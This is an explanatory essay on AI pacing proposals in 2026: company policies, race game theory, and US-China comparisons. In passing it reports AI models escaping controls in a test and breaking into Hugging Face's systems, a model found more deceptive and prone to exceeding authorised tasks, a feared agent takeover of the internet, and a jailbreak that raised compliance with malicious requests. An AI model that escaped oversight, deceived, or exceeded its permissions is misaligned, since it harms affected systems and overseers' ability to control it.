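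Anthropic kept making the national argument through the spring. In May 2026 it published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, and wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". It thought they had a substantial lead in computing power and mainly needed to avoid squandering it. In June, the same month Anthropic asked for an option to pause, Amodei published an essay that treated cooperation mostly as an alliance of democracies protected by export controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

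OpenAI's reply also had a precedent in *Our principles*, where Altman (2026) had written in April that the key decisions about AI should be settled by democratic processes "and not just made by AI labs". He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In May 2025 he had told the Senate that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be disastrous. A government that sets the pace of AI needs some power to tell a company to wait, so his new position brought him closer to the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023.

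In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The signatories feared that companies were close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need.

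The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, so some of them had a large say in how fast their companies moved. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to a headline collected by The AI Daily Brief. But the signatories asked for tools without committing anyone to use them, which made the letter easy to sign.

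The signatories blamed both commercial and national competition, writing that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for dropping its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, who had defended that decision, also signed the statement. Anthropic had now responded to rivals' unwillingness to pause in two ways, first by dropping its own promise and then by trying to get rivals to join a pause.

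### OpenAI holds back its own models

OpenAI began slowing down because of its own models' behavior. Some had escaped their controls during a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and in August the company slowed work on Astra because it might be rated Critical for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

On 18 August, OpenAI cited both events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It announced work on securing its research environments, monitoring more of the reasoning that models write out before they act, and alignment research. These reasons would hold even if no other company or country were building AI. Axios reported that month that OpenAI had also decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

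OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, releasing the model 27 days after its first warning. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

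OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution than any of the statements, because the company gave up a product it was about to sell while its competitors kept selling theirs. Companies had been describing this kind of unilateral decision as nearly impossible. OpenAI's loss was limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

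### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. That week, some Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI's current course could lead to human extinction. According to Puel, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay soon after it came out.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI progress had been speeding up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he thought every company should treat as its own. He said Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. He worried that in six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

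He also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do deceive people and act on their own, so he thought even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it works only if companies spend the time on safety research, and he acknowledged that pacing could otherwise be "an empty exercise".

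His plan had three steps, which could overlap:

- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify an agreement.

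Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The other two steps depend on others. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals in which rivals agree to hold back.

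The unilateral promise therefore covers inspection but not speed. An evaluator inside Anthropic could report that the company was moving too fast, but the first step would not require the company to slow down. Inspection still matters for pacing, because no company can rely on a joint limit unless someone can check that the others are keeping to it.

### Washington's response

President Trump and others objected that slowing down would help China. Amodei himself had made the same argument in January, and it applies even if every American company slows down together, since Chinese developers would not be part of the agreement.

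The administration still accepted some of what he had asked for. On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Amodei later wrote that the Accord encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to embedded evaluators.

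On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for AI companies to carry out their promises about how they supervise themselves. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines are short, but neither requires the companies to train or release models more slowly.

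Also in September, while hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed the plan. The US government had called AI a race for global dominance, but it now wanted to work with China on at least one part of AI safety. A hotline requires much less trust than a limit on AI development would, because neither country has to give anything up. It could still help if, say, an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the second government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

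### Anthropic reaches a threshold

Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy was tested more directly on 10 November, when the company told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research, a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Its shares began trading nine days later.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the warning grew through three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. By 10 November, it had decided that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

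The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report covered a single model, while the other statement was about the direction of the company's research. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, as well as one it has observed. That rule makes sense because most measures of progress lag behind the work that produced it, so a company that waited for proof would act too late.

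Outsiders had already suspected that the threshold was close. METR, which had access to the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

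METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This precaution makes sense whether a company is worried about the pace of AI or guarding trade secrets. The determination of 10 November therefore rests on forecasts that nobody outside the company can examine except a few evaluators, who cannot discuss them.

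### Did the policy require a delay?

Since February, Anthropic's policy has made any duty to delay depend on what its competitors do, under the rules in Appendix A, so crossing the threshold did not by itself oblige the company to stop. November was the first time those rules could have applied to a threshold Anthropic said it had met.

As the leader, Anthropic would have had to wait if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similarly capable model. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", which made it hard to argue that Anthropic had such evidence. He had also said in September that AI was speeding up its own development across the industry. The duty to wait therefore didn't apply unless "soon" meant less than a few months.

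The duty to match careful competitors probably didn't apply either. It applies only when there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful, and after the Hugging Face incident Anthropic could hardly have been sure that OpenAI was. The remaining rule, on copying a rival's better safeguard, never requires a delay.

On the public evidence, Appendix A left Anthropic free to carry on because of its competitors in the United States, and China played no part. Oddly, the rules' duty to delay weakens as the race gets closer, which is when companies are most tempted to hurry.

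Anthropic has not published its own interpretation of the determination, but it told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow. Zinner found no announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who follow its safety commitments had to learn of the decision from a document written for buyers of its shares. Anthropic plans other work at this level, such as using AI to look for insider threats from "humans as well as AI systems themselves". If it continues partly because of what its rivals are doing, it must explain that in its next Risk Report, due by February 2027.

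### The pauses of 30 November

Twenty days after the determination, Anthropic slowed down. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

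Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He described it as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This wording presents the delay as a choice rather than an RSP requirement, which fits the reading of Appendix A above.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. If so, six weeks now bring as much progress as twelve did then. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the company will probably lose less than six weeks of progress. The delay slows the company's development but doesn't cancel out the speedup.

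Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving AI. Three such models a year would mean six weeks of waiting. The company could still use its older models in the meantime. Amodei presented the rule only as a small first step towards a speed limit.

Most of the essay was about law. Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation, which the table compares with what Anthropic does already.

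| Principle | What the law would do | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require developers to assess the risks of models they sell | Publishes Risk Reports |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or organisations they license | Let METR review part of its August report |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
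| Speed limit | Stop AI from fully taking over the development of its successors | Is trying the 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Block training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security improve too | Has delayed pretraining and paused general release |

The last principle is close to the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and removed in February 2026. It would forbid developers to train or release a model whose capabilities exceeded its safeguards, but it would apply to every company and the government would enforce it. Asking Congress for such a rule is consistent with Anthropic's statement in February that it could not make the guarantee alone. However, the proposal depends on Congress acting, and one reason Anthropic gave in February for rewriting its policy was a political climate hostile to regulation.

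Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and said that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points. These provisions would make the proposal more expensive for AI companies, including Anthropic, than a federal law that replaced state rules.

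Amodei also promised, in a parenthesis in the essay, that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely. This promise is firmer than the RSP about what Anthropic would do, because he set no conditions about rivals. It is much vaguer about when, because he named no test that would show the company had reached that belief.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards.

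OpenAI proposed that developers move through a series of thresholds, showing at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, explains that the first check would test how well people can monitor a model. To help locate the thresholds, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely options. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text, but it doesn't show which skills a model has gained. OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and what a company must do to pass it.

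In October, OpenAI defined pacing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* as a mixture of collective action by the labs, government measures to change their incentives, and international collaboration. That month, Altman took employees through three ideas for pacing that the industry had discussed. The Information expected, in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, that OpenAI would struggle to get all the leading developers to agree.

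OpenAI also said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this had weakened its competitive position. It argued that a lab which holds back alone can fall behind, whereas under shared rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. Anthropic had made the same argument in February. Both companies had paused anyway, so the fear of falling behind had not made a unilateral pause impossible, at least not a short one.

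### What happened to the argument about China

Amodei still made the national argument in November, writing that stopping AI development was undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In January, that had been a reason not to slow down at all, but by November it was a reason to limit how far America slowed.

The argument for a slower pace depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei claimed in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Companies that slow down equally stay in the same order, so the commercial claim is fairly easy to accept, but the claim about the national lead needs more support. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and all of them stop for six weeks while Chinese companies continue. The lead shrinks to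 about seven and a half months, a loss America could probably accept. But Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", which would use up the whole lead unless Chinese progress also slowed.

He therefore paired pacing with measures to slow China. In Part 2 he summarised the third step of his plan as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz reports that he backed three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and argued that America had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar case in 2024 for giving up part of a lead to work on safety. Anthropic had wanted chip controls long before it wanted pacing, but the controls now had the second purpose of limiting how much ground America would lose to China by slowing down.

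The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adds in *How to pace the US frontier* that American restraint could itself slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to draw on if American companies had less capable models. This answers Trump's objection only to the extent that Chinese developers rely on American models. Regardless, the argument supports starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later, instead of waiting for an international agreement.

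Negotiating cooperation with China while keeping export controls in place is also difficult. China may see little reason to limit its own AI for a country that is trying to keep it behind. Amodei could answer that the controls give China a reason to bargain, but then America would have to be willing to relax them in return.

OpenAI put less weight on beating a rival. On 21 September it proposed international standards, with common measurements and ways of reporting incidents, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The section headed "The United States should lead" calls for America to lead the writing of shared rules, much as Altman had suggested to the Senate in 2023. In the same document, OpenAI listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, which is the development that the July signatories wanted the option to slow. OpenAI's November post looks at AI through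 "commercial, national, and human" lenses, and begins the national one with countries' growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

### Critics who distrust the companies

Some critics objected more to companies setting the pace than to slowing down. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, distrusts industry self-regulation. He has some reason to, since Anthropic dropped its last public promise to pause when it decided that the promise no longer made sense. Amodei's answer is to ask for legislation, but until Congress passes a law, Anthropic can end the six-week delay and the 14-day wait whenever it wants.

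*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly representing people from around the world, rather than companies or national governments, decide how fast frontier AI should advance. That would remove the conflict of interest, but the assembly would still need governments to make companies obey it.

Mowshowitz criticizes the strategy behind the essays, the "race to the top". Amodei admits that this strategy works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. But he concedes that it still works to some extent when Anthropic is behind. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason for Anthropic to race less hard, and he doubts that the company's current practices would be safe enough even if everyone copied them.

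It isn't clear how much the November pause hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's public offering had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier, and that its shares jumped on news of the pause. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have been relieved that the company was taking fewer risks. Holden Karnofsky had expected a lone pause to help rivals attract money, but investors did not react that way, at least on the first day.

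## Does the argument from a race hold up?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because careless competitors might carry on, and President Trump objected to a slowdown because it would help China. Both relied on some version of this argument:

1. A rival will build the technology whatever the developer does.
2. The rival is less careful, or its lead would be worse for the world.
3. A developer that holds back slows only itself.
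4. So holding back raises the total risk.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's warning in September 2026 that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if the projects avoided those risks, Amodei wrote, they could "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard takes Amodei to think that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

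The conclusion can seem inevitable to anyone who accepts the other three statements, but it also depends on how big each effect is.

### A race between two developers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the argument works. Suppose developers A and B are building the same powerful AI, and each can be careful or fast. If the developer that finishes first was careful, the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent. If it was fast, the chance is 25 per cent. When both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. When only one is fast, it finishes first 80 per cent of the time.

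A's decision also depends on how much it minds losing to B. In the table, A's own safe success is worth 100 to it and a disaster is worth 0. B's safe success would be worth 60 to A if A were a mild rival, and 20 if it were hostile.

| A | B | A leads | B leads | Total risk of disaster | A's average score, mild rivalry | A's average score, hostile rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50% | 50% | 5% | 76 | 57 |
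| Fast | Careful | 80% | 20% | 21% | 71 | 64 |
| Careful | Fast | 20% | 80% | 21% | 55 | 31 |
| Fast | Fast | 50% | 50% | 25% | 60 | 45 |

Under mild rivalry, careful play is stable. If B is careful, A scores 76 by being careful too and only 71 by rushing. But if B rushes, A does better by rushing too, so a race is also stable once it has started. With these scores, A should rush if it thinks B is more than about 48 per cent likely to be rushing.

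Under hostile rivalry, A scores more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and score 45, when they could have scored 57 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses it to present the case for racing, then argues against that case. One of the paper's objections is that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, whereas the dilemma treats the opponent's choice as fixed.

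A competitor clause can change the outcome because it works as a promise to match what the other side does. Suppose B will be careful for as long as A is, but will rush as soon as A does. A can no longer get the 64 points for rushing alone. It gets 57 if both are careful and 45 if both rush, so even a hostile A stays careful. For this to work, B must be able to see what A is doing and respond before A has an unbeatable lead.

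The same clause does harm when the developers misread each other. If each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a careful rival for a fast one, at least one will start rushing by mistake 19 per cent of the time. The other will match it, which raises the total risk from 5 per cent to almost 9 per cent.

OpenAI's clause requires it to confirm what a rival has done before lowering its safeguards, so it should stay careful when it is unsure. Anthropic's current policy is roughly the reverse, because the company may treat competitors as if they were rushing when it can't tell whether they are being careful.

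### When does holding back make the world less safe?

The argument from a race never holds up in the table. If B is rushing, A lowers the total risk from 25 per cent to 21 per cent by being careful. If A is hostile, it still has a reason to rush, because it would lose by being careful, but its restraint would not endanger everyone else.

Restraint raises the total risk only if B is considerably more dangerous than A when both are rushing. With these odds, B's chance of causing a disaster would have to be above 38 per cent, compared with A's 25. At 50 per cent, the total risk would be 41 per cent if A was careful and 37.5 per cent if A rushed, so the argument for racing would be correct.

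But suppose B gets much of its progress by copying A. When A slows down, B slows down too, and leads 60 per cent of the time instead of 80. The total risk if A is careful is then 32 per cent, which is lower than if it rushed, even though B is just as reckless as before. So a developer that uses this argument needs to know how much more dangerous its rival is, and how much the rival's progress depends on its own.

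Researchers have built much more elaborate models of AI races, and their results depend heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic model of *To regulate or not* (2019), only the developers that cut corners bear the risk, which gives them a reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that everyone suffers equally. The loss then enters every player's calculation in the same way and cancels out, so players race however large the catastrophe would be. This result doesn't apply if a careful winner is less likely to cause the catastrophe than a fast one, as in the table above.

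Delay doesn't always make development safer, even for a developer with no rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each gain in capability. A slower developer knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level. Delay helps only if the added knowledge reduces the danger by more than the extra months increase it.

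### Why more information can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals can be less safe when they know more about each other.

In the model, each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI works safely equals the safety level the team chose. A measure called enmity sets how much the teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

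For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | What they do | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | Choose full safety | 0% |
| Their own capability only | Take more risks the weaker they are | 33% |
| Both teams' capability | The leader takes more risks the smaller its lead | 42% |

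A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts safety slightly, it gains as much from the better chance of winning as it loses from the greater chance of disaster, so it has no reason to cut.

A weak team that knows its own capability realises that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In this example, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of about 1.33, so the winner's average safety is about 0.67 and a disaster happens a third of the time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about developers who are losing.

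When the teams have full information, the stronger one only has to stay ahead of the weaker one. If it leads by 0.3, the highest safety level it can choose and still win is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Close races are common enough to bring the average chance of disaster to 42 per cent.

The result has exceptions. When enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage, it can be safer for both teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Armstrong and his co-authors also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams need to agree not to race.

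The information in this model is about how capable a rival is, but a promise to match a rival's safeguards depends on knowing how careful it is. An inspector could in principle confirm to rivals that a company's safeguards are in place without revealing how strong its next AI model will be. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is partly like this, since METR saw forecasts for future models that Anthropic kept from its competitors.

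The model also supports one argument for trying to get further ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that a neck-and-neck race would push both American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent safety measures, and the company hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the model, a leader that is far enough ahead can be safe without losing the race. But the model leaves out what a losing country might do. A 2025 FP Analytics report cited by Bauschard warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Sarah Kreps is more optimistic. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

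### How far behind are Chinese developers?

China's best public models are about three months behind America's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open model Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

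The gap is even smaller on some measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an independent index when it came out in October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

These comparisons could understate or overstate the gap between American and Chinese models. American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the gap may be wider than measured. But the two measurements of lag cover only open-weight models, and Anthropic thought in May that Chinese labs had begun to keep their best models to themselves, so it may instead be narrower.

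The gap in computing power is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expected the Chinese centre to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculated that the chips produced by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would have roughly 4 per cent of the total computing power of those produced by Nvidia. They thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030.

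Chinese companies are very short of chips but only three months behind, which Anthropic attributes to talented researchers, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation of American models. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes Anthropic's evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax carried out distillation through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ideas also spread between companies. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but rivals learned that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

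Anthropic's own explanation for China's progress is the best evidence against the claim that a developer that holds back slows only itself, and it supports the AI Futures Project's view that American restraint would slow China too. The effect has a limit, because a company that has caught up has nothing left to copy and must make its own discoveries, which requires computing power that China lacks. A short American pause would probably slow China somewhat, but the effect of a long one is much harder to predict.

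Copying also makes a lead less valuable. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line, so neither country can win permanently unless it disables the other. Anthropic partly agrees. It describes a continuing competition for advantage and says the word "race" can give the false impression that one side will win for good.

In May, Arbel and Tokson were sceptical that AI could improve itself quickly enough to give the leader a lasting lead. They argued that technologies usually run into diminishing returns and that China is good at building the power stations AI needs. By November, Anthropic had concluded that its own AI progress was doubling in speed. Returns may still diminish, but the possibility that a lead of a few months could grow deserves more weight now than it did in May.

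### Is China trying to win?

The main challenge to the idea of a race between the United States and China comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), he argued that the story of the two countries racing to dominate the world through AI was fictional when it began and largely still is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his reasoning that nobody can race alone and that China largely did not see AI development as a race. He wrote that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

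He and Kristy Loke set out evidence for this in The Wire China. Most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. They mainly wanted to use AI throughout the economy to help the country move away from growth based on cheap exports.

As of spring 2026, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main AI plan, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, a step described in the article as necessary for a serious state project to build AGI.

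According to a *New Yorker* report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling. In Arbel and Tokson's account, each country speeds up to protect itself, and the other sees this as a threat and speeds up too. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House published *Winning the Race*, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance had made things harder for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one person's account, but it matches what critics of the race story would expect.

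The three pieces aren't independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote one, co-wrote another and co-wrote the paper behind the third. Others who have looked at the same rivalry have come to different conclusions. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Anthropic points out that the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

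The most serious problem with Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is that China doesn't need a national plan for AGI to get it. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is competitive with the best public American models. A government can also change its priorities much faster than it can build data centres. Official documents are good evidence of what China's leaders wanted at the time, but weaker evidence of what they would do if AGI looked close.

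Even so, his argument matters for how much risk the United States should accept. American restraint could not speed up a secret Chinese project if the state were already spending everything it could on it. But the documents suggest that the state is undecided, in which case American behaviour may influence its decision and there is more to lose by racing.

### Are Chinese developers less careful?

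Chinese companies have made safety promises much like the American ones. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance, which included red-teaming their models.

The closest Chinese equivalent to the American labs' frameworks appeared in July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider harm to society. Under it, a developer sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. The developer strengthens safeguards and limits release if a model crosses a yellow line, and suspends development or release if it crosses a red line.

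The red lines work like the thresholds in Anthropic's original policy. But the framework is guidance for developers and doesn't bind companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot.

The evidence about these companies' own models is less reassuring. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested.

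Anthropic competes with these companies, and the US government has told the centre to assess adversaries' AI, so neither is a neutral judge. The difference between 94 and 8 per cent is still too large to dismiss. It shows that DeepSeek's model was easy to misuse, but it is weak evidence about whether Chinese labs would lose control of a much more powerful system.

Open release adds to the problem. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that Chinese AI services for the public must undergo security assessments and register their algorithms in China, but the rules give China no power to recall copies of a model downloaded abroad. American chip controls provide no way to recall those copies either.

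An American lab can therefore reasonably claim that many Chinese rivals take fewer precautions against misuse. To justify going faster, it also has to show that its rushed model would be much safer than theirs. The lab's record also matters, and OpenAI's includes the break-in at Hugging Face.

The other worry, about a world in which China leads, applies even if no one is careless. Anthropic fears that AI would let an authoritarian state monitor and repress people with fewer human enforcers. Bauschard accepts that democracies need to keep up, but asks what China would lead in, since a better chatbot is no use in a war unless the country can also build the drones, power the factories and train the engineers. He also notices a contradiction in Amodei's essay, in which Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control but assumes that China's would obey the Chinese government.

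A country that is sure it can control its AI has more to gain from winning the race than one that isn't. The argument for hurrying is weaker when developers are less confident about control, because an AI that nobody controls is dangerous whichever country built it.

### Could anyone check that a rival had stopped?

Even people who want both countries to slow down can doubt that either would keep its word. Anthropic described this problem in June 2026, when it called for an option to pause. It wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The chips also have many other uses, and whoever secretly continues "could inherit the lead". Arms control treaties have faced similar problems, but Anthropic noted that they took decades to develop, longer than it thinks the world has.

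Goldstein adds that Anthropic's analysis didn't mention China, whose participation a global pause would require. He expects China to refuse, and believes its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce America's advantage. He offers no evidence about its motives, and the public record is more mixed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that the chair's statement at China's World AI Conference in July 2026 recorded an agreement to set up an international AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. But joining an organisation is a much smaller commitment than stopping a training run, so this doesn't show that China would accept a pause.

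Some checks are already possible. Cottier and Bye worked out the size of a Huawei data centre from satellite images, so a large new site would be hard to hide. But images can't show what the chips are doing, so a company could claim to be only serving customers while it trained a new model on the same machines. To detect this, inspectors would need access to the data centres or some way to monitor the chips.

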